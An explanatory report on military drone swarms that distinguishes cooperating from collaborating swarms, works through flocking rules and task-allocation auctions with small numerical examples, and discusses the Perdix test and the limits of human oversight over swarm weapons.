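# Cooperation and Collaboration in Military Drone Swarms, and the Limits of Human Oversight

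## What a drone swarm is, and how cooperation differs from collaboration

A military drone swarm is a group of uncrewed vehicles that adjust their behaviour to one another without a person steering each one. The vehicles may fly, drive, sail or dive. Armed forces hope to use swarms to search large areas, guard ships and convoys, deceive radars, and send more attackers than a defence can engage. The idea comes partly from animals. An ant responds in simple ways to what is close to it, yet the colony finds food and builds nests that no single ant could plan. Engineers call such group behaviour emergent, meaning that it arises from the members' interactions and is not programmed into any single member.

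There is no generally agreed definition of a swarm. *Swarm Robotics* (Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, 2020), a study for the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), uses a working definition of several robots that coordinate their actions to work collectively towards a goal. The number of vehicles does not settle whether a group is a swarm, as some of the experts cited in the study would accept two, while others want at least forty.

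The word "swarm" also has an older military sense, in which several units converge on a target from different directions and then scatter again. Horse archers fought this way in the fourth century. This tactic doesn't require machines, and a group of drones mapping a forest isn't using it. The rest of this section is about the machines and how they relate to one another.

### Three things that share the name

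Many so-called swarms are groups of drones that each have a human pilot. In *Swarm Robotics*, Joyce (2020), an Australian Army officer who had worked on uncrewed aircraft for fourteen years, compares them to Second World War bomber formations, whose pilots kept together by radio. Joyce points out that the people in such a group do all the sensing, reasoning and adapting. If ten operators send ten drones at one vehicle, any coordination takes place among the operators.

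Light shows differ from swarms because a central system controls the drones. At the 2018 Winter Olympics the chip maker Intel flew 1,218 drones, a record at the time, and according to Ekelhof and Persi Paoli an external computer commanded every one of them. *Designing for Doctrine*, from the US Air Force's Air University, describes how one central system generally sends each drone its movements step by step, as if the drone were a pixel on a screen. Nothing in that scheme makes the neighbours close the gap if one drone drops out. The distinction is a little blurred, since drones in a show may carry collision-avoidance software, which gives them some limited awareness of each other.

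The same confusion appears in reports of combat. On 5 and 6 January 2018, thirteen drones carrying explosives attacked a Russian airbase in Syria, and journalists called it the first drone swarm attack in history. According to Joyce, each drone had a pre-programmed flight plan and sensed only its own location, so it could not detect that the defenders were tracking it, or react. The defenders forced six to land by electronic means and shot down the other seven with missiles. Joyce classes the drones with the German V-1 flying bombs of the Second World War, because each machine followed its own course.

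A drone swarm is a group whose members sense their surroundings, including one another, and change what they do in response. In *Unleash the Swarm*, the defence analyst Scharre (2015) writes that "a deluge is not a swarm", and that a wolf pack is quite different from a group of wolves. One way to check would be to remove one vehicle, or put an obstacle in front of it, and see whether the others change their behaviour.

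Some writers define swarms much more narrowly. An article in War on the Rocks, an American national security magazine, does not count drones that follow a leader, or a hundred drones run by one person, as a swarm. Its two writers say they have seen no true swarm anywhere. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli, by contrast, treat leader-following as an ordinary way to coordinate a swarm. A claim that swarms do or do not exist is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the speaker's definition.

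### Reacting to neighbours and working to a shared goal

Groups whose vehicles adjust to one another have one of two designs. From here on, cooperation means swarming in which each vehicle responds by fixed rules to what it senses nearby. Collaboration means swarming in which the vehicles exchange information and divide up work to reach a shared goal. The table compares these designs with the two kinds of group that are not swarms.

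| Kind of group | What each vehicle holds in memory | What it senses | What it sends | Does it represent a shared goal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individually piloted drones | Little beyond what it needs to fly | Whatever its pilot needs to see | Video and flight data to its pilot | No; the pilots share one |
| Pre-programmed drones | Its own route and timings | Its own position, perhaps obstacles | Nothing, or status reports to a central computer | No; the planner had one |
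| Cooperating swarm | A set of rules and its own state | Neighbours and obstacles close by | Nothing, or a simple signal to any vehicle in range | No; the designer chose rules to serve one |
| Collaborating swarm | The task, a plan, and which vehicle is doing what | Its surroundings, supplemented by reports from the others | Messages with specific content, often to a particular vehicle | Yes |

Ten drones searching a square of farmland could be designed to cooperate or to collaborate. In a cooperating design, each drone might steer away from any other that comes too close and turn back at the edge of the square. The drones will spread out and cover most of the ground. If one crashes, its neighbours drift into the space because nothing there repels them any longer. But no drone keeps a record of which fields still need searching, so some may be searched three times and others missed. In a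 collaborating design, each drone keeps a map of the square, marks the fields it has searched and sends these updates to the others. If one drone stops transmitting, the others can see that its remaining fields are unsearched and unclaimed, and one of them takes over those fields.

Drones can divide up a task without acting as a single agent. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Conceptualising Agency in Swarms* discusses a 2023 demonstration in which the Australian Army flew one swarm for surveillance and another to jam enemy communications. The article argues that if each surveillance drone is simply assigned a segment of the area, it has a local goal, and its failure leaves a hole in the map. It makes sense to treat the swarm as a single agent with a single goal only if the remaining drones can rearrange themselves to cover the missing segment. The article does not report which design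 the Army flew, so the example clarifies the concept but is not evidence of how the demonstrated swarm worked.

Engineers sometimes call the second design intentional, meaning that the drone's memory contains some description of the finished task and its software uses that description to select actions. The term does not imply that the machine wants anything or is aware of anything. A car's route planner is intentional in this sense because it holds a description of a future state (the car at its destination) and compares possible actions by how well they lead there, whereas a thermostat simply turns on the heating when the temperature drops below a set point. An engineer with access to a drone's code could check whether it meets this definition.

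Parker's *ALLIANCE* describes an older software system for teams of dissimilar robots on missions made up of loosely connected subtasks. Each robot selects its own actions based on the mission's requirements, the other robots' activities, the conditions around it and its own internal state. Part of the mechanism is called "impatience" and "acquiescence". These names can mislead because they sound like moods, but they refer to mathematical quantities whose formulas people wrote. Humans also set the goals of any robotic swarm, whether those goals apply to single vehicles or to the whole swarm.

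*UAV Swarming* (Clough, 2002), a paper from the US Air Force Research Laboratory, is the military text that comes closest to separating behaviour based on stimulus and response from behaviour based on intent. It defines swarming as autonomous individuals relying on local sensing and reactive behaviours, whose interactions produce a global behaviour. It contrasts this with deliberate behaviour, in which the members have a plan, and each has a role and knows the roles of the others. Unlike reaction, prediction requires an internal model of the world. Clough calls the two categories "swarm" and "team", and calling them cooperation and collaboration is one convention among several.

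Clough compares swarms with teams mostly by looking at animals, and his rule of thumb is that "Stupid Things Swarm, Smart Things Team". Swarms are robust because any member can replace any other, but they are also wasteful. By one estimate he cites, ants are productive only 40% of the time. Teams are efficient, but losing one specialist may cripple them. A team with a plan is also predictable, while one can describe a swarm's performance only as a probability distribution.

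The list applies only partly to machines. Software can reassign a role when a specialist is lost, which a team of animals may be unable to do, and *ALLIANCE* was written to make mixed teams tolerant of faults. The point about predictability has held up better. Clough admitted that his laboratory found its rules by trial and error, with a simulation that at first would "miserably fail", and he hoped that computers could evolve better rules. Eighteen years later, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli still found no general method for explaining how individual rules produce group behaviour.

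Clough gave cost as a major reason to choose the cruder design. He put the price of flight control software at close to $600 a line in 2002 and expected autonomous aircraft to need millions of lines. A drone that only reacts needs no models or plans, so it can leave out whole blocks of code. It also needs no long-range radio link to the rest of the group, which matters if an enemy is jamming.

### The same words in other hands

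The most systematic recent attempt to fix the terms leads to a different map. Karam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboration in Multi-Robot Systems*, a survey of civilian robotics, start from the complaint that researchers use cooperation, coordination and collaboration interchangeably. They offer four definitions, each of which refers back to cooperation:

- Cooperation is the non-adversarial intention to contribute to a shared goal or a set of related tasks. It requires no communication.
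- Coordination is cooperation in which robots exchange information to plan their actions, so that they carry out interdependent tasks more effectively than one robot could alone.
- Capability complementarity is cooperation in which robots combine their abilities on a task that none of them could do individually.
- Collaboration is all of these at once.

Their example is a warehouse where identical robots have to move packages to a loading zone. A small package takes one robot, a medium one takes two and a large one takes three. If the robots only cooperate, each goes for a package at random or for whichever looks best to it. Two may head for the same small package, and anything too heavy for one robot stays where it is unless enough robots happen to choose it at the same time, which is complementarity by luck. If they coordinate, each broadcasts which package it is going for, so they stop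 duplicating work and blocking each other's paths, but they still move only small packages. If they collaborate, they also share information about package sizes and arrange who will lift what with whom, which lets them move every package.

When the ten drones over the farmland share a map, they collaborate in the sense used here, but Karam and colleagues would say that they coordinate, because a single drone could search any one of the fields. They distinguish tasks that one machine can do from tasks that need several, regardless of whether the machines react or plan. Drones that only steer clear of each other are harder to classify. The formal definition of coordination requires an exchange of information, but the accompanying explanation also allows for robots that follow compatible rules, and the survey classifies flocking as coordination. Their scheme treats cooperation as a kind of intention,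 which a cooperating swarm lacks in the sense used here. The survey acknowledges that "intention" is an awkward word for engineered systems.

An earlier tradition in robotics sorted groups by their composition. Parker's handbook chapter *Multiple Mobile Robot Systems* (2008) distinguishes swarms, which are typically designed for large numbers of identical robots, from teams of dissimilar ones. When the robots differ, it matters which one does what, so assigning tasks (task allocation) becomes a problem of its own. The distinction between identical and dissimilar robots overlaps with the one between reacting and planning but does not match it exactly, because identical drones can also divide up a task. Parker calls what the robots do under *ALLIANCE* "cooperative", though it is collaboration in the sense used here. Other roboticists call both designs cooperation and distinguish them as emergent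 and intentional.

Military writers are no more consistent. Scharre's examples of "autonomous cooperative behavior" include boats that shift position to meet a threat to the ship they guard, communications networks that repair themselves, and drones that vote on a target's identity. Most of these require exchanging information towards a common end, which this report calls collaboration. The same essay also describes ants as cooperating when they drag large prey home, so Scharre's term covers both cooperation and collaboration.

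The Air Force Research Laboratory, Clough's institution, later came to dislike the word "swarming" and preferred "distributed collaborative systems". Kristen Kearns, who led its work on autonomy, explained in *Military Beefs Up Research* that swarming fish and birds "don't collaborate much", and that the laboratory expected to gain capability from collaboration. Her distinction is about as close as a military source comes to the usage in this report. Yet *A Framework for Safely Scaling Multi-Agent Teams*, in the Australian Army's journal, defines swarming as a structured and coordinated collaboration between capabilities of the same type. Some experts interviewed for the UNIDIR study thought it was unhelpful to separate swarming from teaming. Because sources use these terms so differently, a label on a weapon or in a press release is poor evidence of what the weapon does, and it is safer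 to ask what each vehicle stores, senses and transmits.

### What an observer can tell from outside

Someone facing a swarm usually cannot ask those questions. *Defining the Swarm* (Haider and Schmidt, 2022) starts from this difficulty. Haider and Schmidt, both German officers at NATO's Joint Air Power Competence Centre, wrote it while a NATO group on uncrewed aircraft was trying to agree on terminology. They noticed that different communities need different things from a definition. A commander who wants to use a swarm cares about its capabilities, how it is commanded and what part humans play, since law and rules of engagement depend on them. A developer cares about the level of autonomy and how to build it. A defender cares most about the number of approaching vehicles and their visible behaviour, and little about whether software or a room full of pilots controls them.

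The two officers wanted a definition that every community could share, because separate definitions would have invited misunderstanding. They define a swarm by its outward appearance, as a formation of multiple entities that display coordinated behaviour towards an objective. They chose broad terms deliberately. "Multiple" means any number above one, "formation" implies no particular spacing, and "display" does not specify how the coordination comes about. They leave autonomy, collective intelligence and the degree of human involvement to subordinate terms such as "smart swarm" or "autonomous swarm", because an observer cannot determine whether coordinated movement results from collective intelligence or from some other means of control. They advise treating several vehicles that seem to operate together as a swarm until proven otherwise.

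This definition seems sensible for a defender with seconds to spare, but it includes nearly everything that Joyce wanted to exclude. Thirteen pre-programmed aircraft converging on an airbase would qualify as a swarm if their movements looked coordinated. Differences that can't be seen from outside can also matter a good deal in combat. Pre-programmed drones leave a gap when one is lost, a cooperating swarm may close the gap, and a collaborating swarm may send another drone against the lost drone's target. Haider and Schmidt acknowledge that future sensors aided by artificial intelligence might detect such functions from outside, and that the definition could then include them.

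### Command, control and coordination

Lawyers and diplomats mostly want to know what role people play in a swarm. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli divide the question into three layers. Command is the orders that humans give to the swarm. Control, in their technical sense, is the architecture that distributes those orders and the resulting tasks among the vehicles. Coordination is how the vehicles carry out the tasks together. During an operation, people act mainly through command. They shape control and coordination beforehand, when they design the swarm.

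Orders to a swarm can be more or less specific. An operator may tell it to go to an area, look for red objects and form a boundary around them, if someone has programmed what counts as a red object and as a boundary. Such orders worked in tests by 2020, but "take that hill" was beyond what swarms could do. The operator may instead select one behaviour from a stored library, approve or reject a plan the vehicles propose, or set limits on where and when the swarm may operate.

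For control, the study describes four architectures:

- Under centralised control one vehicle receives the orders and gives every other vehicle its task. If it is lost, the role can pass to another by a simple rule, for instance to the vehicle with the lowest tail number.
- Under hierarchical control several "squad leaders" pass orders down to the vehicles beneath them.
- Under ensemble-level control the order goes to the whole group at once, and each vehicle works out how to act on it.
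- Under behavioural control every vehicle carries the same kind of stored library, and the operator determines which behaviour runs.

Cooperation and collaboration differ at the coordination layer. Vehicles cooperate when they react to one another without messages, which the study calls emergent coordination, and collaborate when they vote or bid against each other for tasks. They may also use a utility function, a formula that scores each possible action by its costs and its contribution to a common aim, such as minimizing damage to a ship. This formula represents the goal about as explicitly as possible. Real systems can mix these methods. For example, a swarm might share data by consensus but choose its route by following a leader.

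Ekelhof and Persi Paoli rank the four architectures for resilience, predictability, the operator's influence, speed and technical sophistication, and none ranks first on all five. A centralised swarm is comparatively predictable but depends on the vehicle in charge. An ensemble does not depend on any one vehicle, but its operator may be unable to predict what particular vehicles will do. The rankings are the researchers' own judgments, based on literature and interviews, and were made when they believed no military swarm was operational.

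Two other terms describe a person's role in a decision to attack. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each attack. With a human on the loop, the system can proceed by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Both terms were developed around single weapons and are harder to apply to a swarm. In one arrangement described in the UNIDIR study, an operator chooses the target and authorises the swarm as a whole to engage it, and the swarm then selects which vehicle will strike, based on distance and payload. The operator has approved the attack but not the choice of vehicle. Whether that is enough depends on what level of human control is required. Many governments and campaigners call for "meaningful human control", roughly that people understand and effectively direct each use of force, but the study found no shared understanding of what the phrase requires in practice.

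The study also objects to diplomats' focus on the final decision to fire. Analysts who nominate targets, planners who choose the weapon and commanders who set its limits all exercise some control before a swarm takes off. On this view, communication among the drones does not inevitably remove human control, although in some circumstances it may. That is a fair correction, but planning cannot replace a check on unforeseen events, and the person in or on the loop still has to keep up with those. Clough wrote in 2002 that an operator could be asked to approve every lethal action, but that with many drones and many targets the requests might overwhelm both the operators and the communication system.

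## Swarming by local rules: computer flocks and the Perdix test of 2016

The best-known rules for a cooperating swarm come from computer animation. In the 1980s, animators had to script a path for every bird in a flock, which was tedious and made collisions hard to prevent. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, instead programmed the behaviour of a single bird, made many copies and let them interact. The copies, which he called "boids", formed flocks although nothing in the program described a flock.

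### Three rules

Each boid avoids collisions with nearby flockmates and tries to match their speed and heading and stay close to them. Engineers now usually call these rules separation, alignment and cohesion. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* calls them the skeleton of swarm logic.

Separation depends only on the neighbours' positions, and alignment only on their velocities. A boid that matches its neighbours' velocity is unlikely to hit them soon, so alignment prevents many collisions before separation is needed. Cohesion is weak in the middle of a flock, where a boid has neighbours on all sides, and strong at the edge, where they are all on one side.

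Reynolds gave the rules in words. For a simple mathematical version, take a drone at position x with velocity v, which senses n neighbours. Neighbour j has position xⱼ and velocity vⱼ, and is a distance dⱼ away. Each rule produces a request to accelerate in some direction:

- Separation: s = Σ (x − xⱼ) / dⱼ³. Each neighbour pushes the drone directly away with strength 1/dⱼ², so a neighbour at half the distance pushes four times as hard.
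- Alignment: a = (Σ vⱼ)/n − v. This is the neighbours' average velocity minus the drone's own.
- Cohesion: c = (Σ xⱼ)/n − x. This points from the drone to the average position of its neighbours.

The drone multiplies each request by a weight, adds the results and changes its velocity accordingly. In an early version of Reynolds's model, attraction and repulsion varied linearly with distance, and the flock bounced as if on springs. Weighting them by the inverse square of the distance made the motion look more natural and agreed better with measurements of schooling fish.

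### One step for three drones

Suppose three drones are flying straight ahead, side by side. The middle drone is 10 metres from the left one and 20 metres from the right one. From left to right, their speeds are 10, 12 and 14 metres per second. Each drone senses others up to 25 metres away, so the left and right drones, which are 30 metres apart, do not sense each other. The weights are 200 for separation, 0.5 for alignment and 0.1 for cohesion, with all quantities in metres and seconds.

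The left drone pushes the middle drone to the right with 200/10² = 2 metres per second squared, and the right drone pushes it to the left with 200/20² = 0.5, which leaves 1.5 to the right. The midpoint between its two neighbours is 5 metres to its right, so cohesion adds 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. Its neighbours' average forward speed is 12, the same as its own, so alignment adds nothing. The middle drone therefore gains 2 metres per second to the right in one second. The table gives the same calculation for all three drones, with movement to the right counted as positive. A real controller would update many times a second, but a one-second step keeps the arithmetic simple.

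| Drone | Sideways position and forward speed at the start | Neighbours it senses | Separation (sideways) | Cohesion (sideways) | Alignment (forwards) | Sideways position and forward speed after one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 m, 10 m/s | Middle | −2 | +1 | +1 | −1 m, 11 m/s |
| Middle | 10 m, 12 m/s | Left and right | +1.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 12 m, 12 m/s |
| Right | 30 m, 14 m/s | Middle | +0.5 | −2 | −1 | 28.5 m, 13 m/s |

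The narrow gap has widened from 10 to 13 metres and the wide one has shrunk from 20 to 16.5. The difference in speed between the fastest and slowest drones has halved. With these weights, two drones on their own would settle about 12.6 metres apart, a spacing the program doesn't specify, because at that distance the push of separation (200/d²) equals the pull of cohesion (0.1d).

The group is also easy to break. If the middle drone crashed at the start, the other two would be out of each other's range and would fly on separately. Reynolds saw the ability to split as an advantage, since real flocks divide to pass an obstacle, but it could be a serious fault in a military swarm.

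Adding up the rules' weighted acceleration requests worked "pretty well" in Reynolds's early simulations, but it failed in emergencies, when two urgent requests in opposite directions could largely cancel out and let the boid fly into a wall. He therefore limited each boid's total acceleration and added the requests in order of priority (separation, then alignment, then cohesion), trimming the one that exceeded the limit.

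This changes the result for the right drone, even though the rules and their weights stay the same. If it can accelerate by at most 2 metres per second squared, separation uses 0.5 and alignment uses 1, which leaves 0.5 for cohesion instead of the 2 in the table. The push from separation and the reduced pull from cohesion now cancel, so the drone doesn't move towards the others in that second.

To follow such rules, a drone needs the relative position and velocity of nearby vehicles and enough computing power for a few short calculations. It doesn't need a map, a list of tasks or a count of the swarm. Reynolds found that giving boids more information could make them behave worse. In an earlier version, each boid steered towards the centre of the entire flock, and a widely scattered flock converged on that point all at once. A limited view can also save computation. If a program compares every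 boid with every other, doubling the flock quadruples the work, whereas a drone that responds only to its near neighbours does about the same amount of work in a swarm of a thousand as in a swarm of ten.

People can still direct a swarm of this kind. Reynolds added a "migratory urge", a pull towards a point that the animator could move, and the flock followed the point. Each boid stores its location but no information about what the flock has accomplished or which member should do what on arrival.

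Real drones must work with imperfect sensors. *The Rise of Intelligent Drone Swarms* (Theraulaz and Hattenberger, 2026) reports that groups of quadcopters have flocked stably despite wind, delays and noisy measurements. Some robots coordinate by vision alone, without satellite navigation or messages. The Star's *Data on animal movements help Hungarian researchers create a swarm* (2024) describes 100 drones in Hungary that avoided collisions and planned their own trajectories without central control, using principles from research on animal movement.

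### How information travels through a swarm

In a Reynolds flock, information spreads by observation. When one boid turns, its neighbours adjust, and the turn spreads. *When drones learn from each other* (Dorigo and Heinrich, 2026) compares this with two other channels, using the example of a swarm inside a partly collapsed building where one drone finds a safe corridor. The drone could send a message to those nearby. The others could watch its movements and infer that it has found a way through. Or it could mark the corridor on a shared map, or leave a digital trace comparable to an ant's scent trail.

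Messages can be fast and precise, but they may saturate the network when many drones transmit at once. Ten drones form 45 pairs, while the 103 drones in the Perdix test form 5,253. Broadcasting reduces the load because one transmission reaches every drone in range, but the drones still have to share the available bandwidth. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli warn that an enemy can also jam explicit communication or send false messages.

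Drones that coordinate by watching each other don't need to transmit, so there is no radio link to jam. But movements can be ambiguous. When a drone turns sharply, its neighbours have to guess whether it has found the corridor or is dodging a fallen beam.

Shared maps and traces let a drone use a discovery after the drone that made it has left. They fail when the information was unrepresentative to begin with or has gone out of date, for example if a corridor collapses after a drone has marked it as safe. If each drone keeps its own copy of the map and updates it by radio, jamming can also leave the copies inconsistent.

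Some coordination needs no communication during the mission. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli compare it to a sports team whose players know what their teammates will do because they are "running the same play". Soldiers practise battle drills for the same reason. The method works only while events resemble those the play or drill was designed for.

Each channel can spread mistakes as well as discoveries. A single false reading can send the whole swarm the wrong way if the drones copy one another too readily, but if they copy too little, each must find the corridor for itself. Dorigo and Heinrich recommend that drones give more weight to reliable signals and keep some ability to explore independently. Their article is a conceptual overview, and they acknowledge that swarms cannot yet adapt this fluidly outside the laboratory.

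A drone might broadcast its position and velocity just to let its neighbours apply Reynolds's rules, so knowing which channel a swarm uses is not enough to tell whether it cooperates or collaborates.

### The Perdix test

In October 2016, three F/A-18 Super Hornet fighters released 103 Perdix drones over China Lake, California, from dispensers that normally hold flares. Engineering students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had designed the original drone, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had adapted it for military use. The Pentagon's Strategic Capabilities Office ran the project and had flown a swarm of 20 in Alaska the year before. According to its *Perdix Fact Sheet*, each drone weighed 290 grams, had a wingspan of 30 centimetres and could fly for more than twenty minutes.

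The Department of Defense announced in January 2017 that the drones had demonstrated "collective decision-making, adaptive formation flying, and self-healing". William Roper, who directed the Strategic Capabilities Office, said the drones were not pre-programmed and shared "one distributed brain". He said every Perdix communicated and collaborated with every other, so the swarm had no leader and could adjust when drones joined or left. FlightGlobal, an aviation news outlet, reported that the drones also transmitted information to command stations.

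The operators called "plays", such as surveilling a field, instead of steering individual drones, and the swarm decided how to run them. The Strategic Capabilities Office maintained that operators could predict the swarm's behaviour because the drones could not change the play. This predictability was fairly limited, since an operator would know that the drones would surveil the field but not which drone would fly where. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli recount that the Air Force's planners asked for a flight plan for each drone, but the drones chose their paths in flight, so the planners had to learn to think of "a box" of airspace instead.

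Neither the announcement nor the fact sheet names an algorithm, explains what the drones' messages contained or defines a collective decision. They give no figures for how many drones failed or how well the swarm performed its task. The most specific result is that the hardware survived ejection at 0.6 times the speed of sound and minus 10 degrees Celsius.

Much of what the Pentagon claimed would also be true of a Reynolds flock, which has no leader, changes shape as it flies and absorbs newcomers. "Self-healing" could mean that another drone took over a lost drone's work, or only that the lost drone's neighbours moved into the gap. A collective decision could be a vote or a turn that spread from neighbour to neighbour.

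The evidence the Pentagon published supports only cooperation, although it described the swarm as collaborating. Two details point towards collaboration. Every drone communicated with every other, which is far more than Reynolds's rules require, and the operators set a task for the whole group. But drones that only spread out over the field by local rules would also have photographed much of it.

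### Why simple rules do not give predictable groups

Reynolds's flocking model contains no hidden randomness, so a boid simulation started twice from exactly the same positions and velocities runs the same way both times. Reynolds still could not predict what his flocks would do. He complained that "these darn boids seem to have a mind of their own!" when deadlines approached, though he enjoyed the surprises before then.

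The difficulty comes from feedback. When one drone moves, its neighbours sense the change and move too, which alters what the first drone senses next. In the three-drone example, the left and right drones cannot sense each other, but each moves the middle one and so affects the other a step later. With a hundred drones, these effects overlap, and drones keep entering and leaving each other's range. The usual way to predict what the group will do is to run a simulation, but its accuracy is limited by how well it models the wind, the sensors and the surroundings.

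Small changes to the rules can also produce a different kind of group. Verdoucq, Trendafilov and colleagues (2025), in *Flocking phase transition and threat responses in bio-inspired autonomous drone swarms*, tested a flocking model based on animal groups. According to Theraulaz and Hattenberger, who took part in the work, each drone responded to only a few of its most influential neighbours, by aligning with them and moving towards them. Depending on the strength of these two rules, the drones either stayed together in a loose cloud or flew as a tightly aligned school.

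Small disturbances caused large responses in a transition region between the two states. When the researchers sent an intruder towards a swarm in that region, the drones quickly turned, spread out and then regrouped. Materials close to a phase transition behave similarly. Theraulaz and Hattenberger want designers to exploit this behaviour, with a stable setting for routine flight and a more sensitive one for exploring or meeting a threat. Switching between the settings would require only a change in the strength of the local rules, without any central control. But a false alarm would presumably provoke as large a reaction as a real intruder, which would be worrying in a group of armed drones.

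Designers usually start with the behaviour they want from the group and have to work back to rules that will produce it. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli find that there seems to be no general method for relating individual rules to group behaviour, which is a practical obstacle as well as a theoretical one. They also cite a warning that giving each vehicle more autonomy may make the whole system much harder to certify as safe.

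Vega and Nowzari (2025), in *Classifying Emergence in Robot Swarms*, argue that whether behaviour counts as emergent depends partly on what the observer knows. They ask the reader to picture six objects moving round a circle at equal distances, and offer four explanations:

- The objects are parts of one rigid body, like the horses on a merry-go-round.
- They are separate, but an outside force or a fixed path carries each one round.
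- Each is a simple robot with a one-bit sensor, which turns one way if it detects another robot ahead and the other way if it doesn't.
- Each robot runs a controller that someone designed to form a circle, and it adjusts its distance from the centre and from its neighbours.

Someone who sees only the movements cannot tell which explanation is right. Vega and Nowzari would call only the third group a swarm. They exclude the fourth because its robots know the group's goal, although many other researchers would include it. A collaborating swarm might fail this test too, because its members may also know the goal. Haider and Schmidt, the NATO officers, started from the same uncertainty but drew the opposite conclusion, defining a swarm by its outward appearance.

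Some of the researchers whom Vega and Nowzari discuss hold that emergence does not depend on the observer. For them, a group-level property is emergent if it is new relative to the parts, whether or not anyone finds it surprising. The observer-based view does fit the fact that an engineer who has simulated a drone swarm thousands of times will be surprised less often than an officer who sees the swarm for the first time. But the engineer has learned from experience with that swarm in those conditions, and still has no way to derive its behaviour from the rules. A change in the wind or the sensors could make that experience a poor guide.

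Researchers are trying to design emergent behaviour. WashU's *An inside look at drone swarm behavior* describes a plan by an engineer named Lyu to induce a chosen group behaviour by determining what information a few coordinating drones share. *Informational Memory Shapes Collective Behavior* (2026) presents a theoretical model of drones that compute with past as well as present information, and indicates that such computation can organise a group in place of instantaneous forces. Reynolds's basic rules use only what a boid senses at that moment, but if drones have memories, their current positions and velocities are no longer enough to predict their next step.

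Vega and Nowzari favour a lower-level swarm that reproduces its behaviours consistently, with something above it to guide it as a sheepdog guides a flock. They had not yet seen an engineered system of that kind. None of these proposals proves that a particular swarm will stay within given limits. Testers can run a swarm many times and count how often each outcome occurs, but they learn little about conditions they did not try. Planners can also restrict where and when the swarm flies, as they did with the box for Perdix. If every drone stays inside the boundary, planners can know what area the swarm will occupy without predicting individual paths, but what the drones do inside it still depends on their rules.

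## Weapons that divide up a task: the CODE and Golden Horde programmes

Suppose ten drones have to search ten areas and each picks an area at random. Each drone has a 9/10 chance of missing a given area, so the chance that all ten miss it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.35. On average, the drones search about 6.5 areas and miss 3.5, because some drones search the same area. If they agree who goes where, they search all ten. If they instead pick at random a second time, with no record of what they have searched, the average rises only to 8.8.

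Random choice is a weak baseline, since drones that only avoid their neighbours would probably spread out better. Planners could cover all ten areas without radio by assigning each drone an area before take-off, but a crash would leave one area uncovered. Collaboration is most useful when something disrupts such a plan.

### Settling which drone does what

The table compares four common methods of task allocation.

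| Method | How it works | What the drones send | Main weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central assignment | One vehicle collects reports and gives every other vehicle a task | Reports to the central vehicle, orders back | New assignments stop if the central vehicle fails or loses its link |
| Leader and followers | Followers keep to a leader's path or take tasks from it | The leader's position or orders | The leader's errors affect all its followers |
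| Consensus | Vehicles compare information, or vote, until they agree | Repeated updates between neighbours | Agreement takes time, and a split group can reach two different answers |
| Auction | Each vehicle calculates its cost for a task, and the cheapest wins | Bids and the names of winners | If a bid goes missing, two vehicles may both act as the winner |

Central assignment resembles air traffic control, in which a control centre coordinates the aircraft and leaves the flying to their pilots. Only a vehicle with the necessary capabilities can take over the central role. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe one arrangement in which a human sets the goals and picks the locations and targets of interest, and a lead vehicle then plans each follower's path. Orders take longer to spread as the group grows, so hierarchies of leaders are thought to work best in small groups.

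Consensus and auctions need no permanent leader. *Decentralized dynamic task allocation for UAVs with limited communication range* (2018) cites a model in which drones around a fire agree on which stretch of its edge each will watch. Auctions produce quick decisions, while consensus eventually gives every drone the same information. In the widely used consensus-based bundle algorithm, drones bid for tasks and then use consensus to agree on the winners.

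A swarm can also allocate tasks without sending bids. If every drone has the same list of positions and tasks and runs the same calculation, each computes the same complete assignment and takes its own part. Lott and Honary (2026) compared six allocation methods in *Decentralized Multi-Robot Task Allocation Under Degraded Communication*. In their main simulation, four robots visited ten targets on a grid under 25 communication conditions. A method of this kind needed the fewest messages, about two for each step a robot took. In a separate test, where the robots had to settle on a complete plan before moving, this method was one of two that reached a stable plan in every condition.

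That second result makes the method look better than it should, because the robots started with identical information and exchanged no bids that could be lost. Drones in combat would have to update their information by radio or with their own sensors. If two drones recorded different positions for a third, their calculations might no longer match.

### An auction with three drones

*Restricted Airspace Protection using Multi-UAV Spatio-Temporal Multi-Task Allocation* (2020) uses a simple rule to settle conflicts. Each drone works out its bids independently, the drones exchange them, and the lowest bidder gets the task. For example, if three drones have to search three areas and each bid is a flight time in minutes, each area goes to the drone with the shortest flight time for it.

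| Drone | North area | East area | West area |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| B | 5 | 12 | 10 |
| C | 8 | 7 | 11 |

Each drone first bids for the area it can reach soonest. A bids 4 for the north, B bids 5 for the north, and C bids 7 for the east. They broadcast these bids, and B gives up the north because A's bid is lower. B cannot beat C's bid for the east, so it bids 10 for the west, which no other drone has bid for. After four broadcasts, every area has one drone.

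The result is workable but not the best available. The flights take 21 minutes in total, and the last drone arrives after 10. If A went west, B north and C east, the total would be 18 minutes and the last drone would arrive after 7. The auction doesn't produce this assignment because nothing in it makes A give up the area it can reach soonest, even when that would reduce the group's total flight time.

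More elaborate auctions, which run for many rounds, can find the best assignment when each drone takes one task. They lose that guarantee when the value of one task to a drone depends on which others it takes. For example, searching two neighbouring areas together takes less time than making two separate trips. The bundle algorithm therefore lets each drone bid for an ordered list of tasks. But if a drone loses a task early in its list, its bids for the later ones no longer hold, because it calculated them assuming it would already have gone to the lost task's location. It has to drop those tasks as well and bid again, so one lost bid can reopen several assignments.

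### What the drones have to share

A drone following Reynolds's rules can treat its neighbours as anonymous moving objects, but a drone bidding for tasks must identify who sent each bid, or it might mistake a forwarded copy for a new competing bid. "The north area" must also refer to the same ground for every drone, which is difficult if satellite navigation fails and each drone estimates its own position. The drones also need compatible clocks, or some other way to tell which of two conflicting messages is newer.

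The drones also need a shared record of the tasks, including which drone has claimed each one and which are finished. They can get some of this information by observing each other. BAE Systems, an arms manufacturer, describes swarming munitions as having a radio or sensors that locate the other members and work out, explicitly or implicitly, what role each is filling. But a drone cannot easily observe which area another drone will search next.

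The messages can be short. *CC-OPI* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) simulates aircraft that carry food and medicine to people trapped after a disaster. With ten aircraft and thirty deliveries, an update on the state of all the tasks takes at most 568 bytes, a few lines of plain text. Reaching another aircraft is much harder. With a radio range of 250 metres, a broadcast under the paper's own method reached only 0.25 receivers on average.

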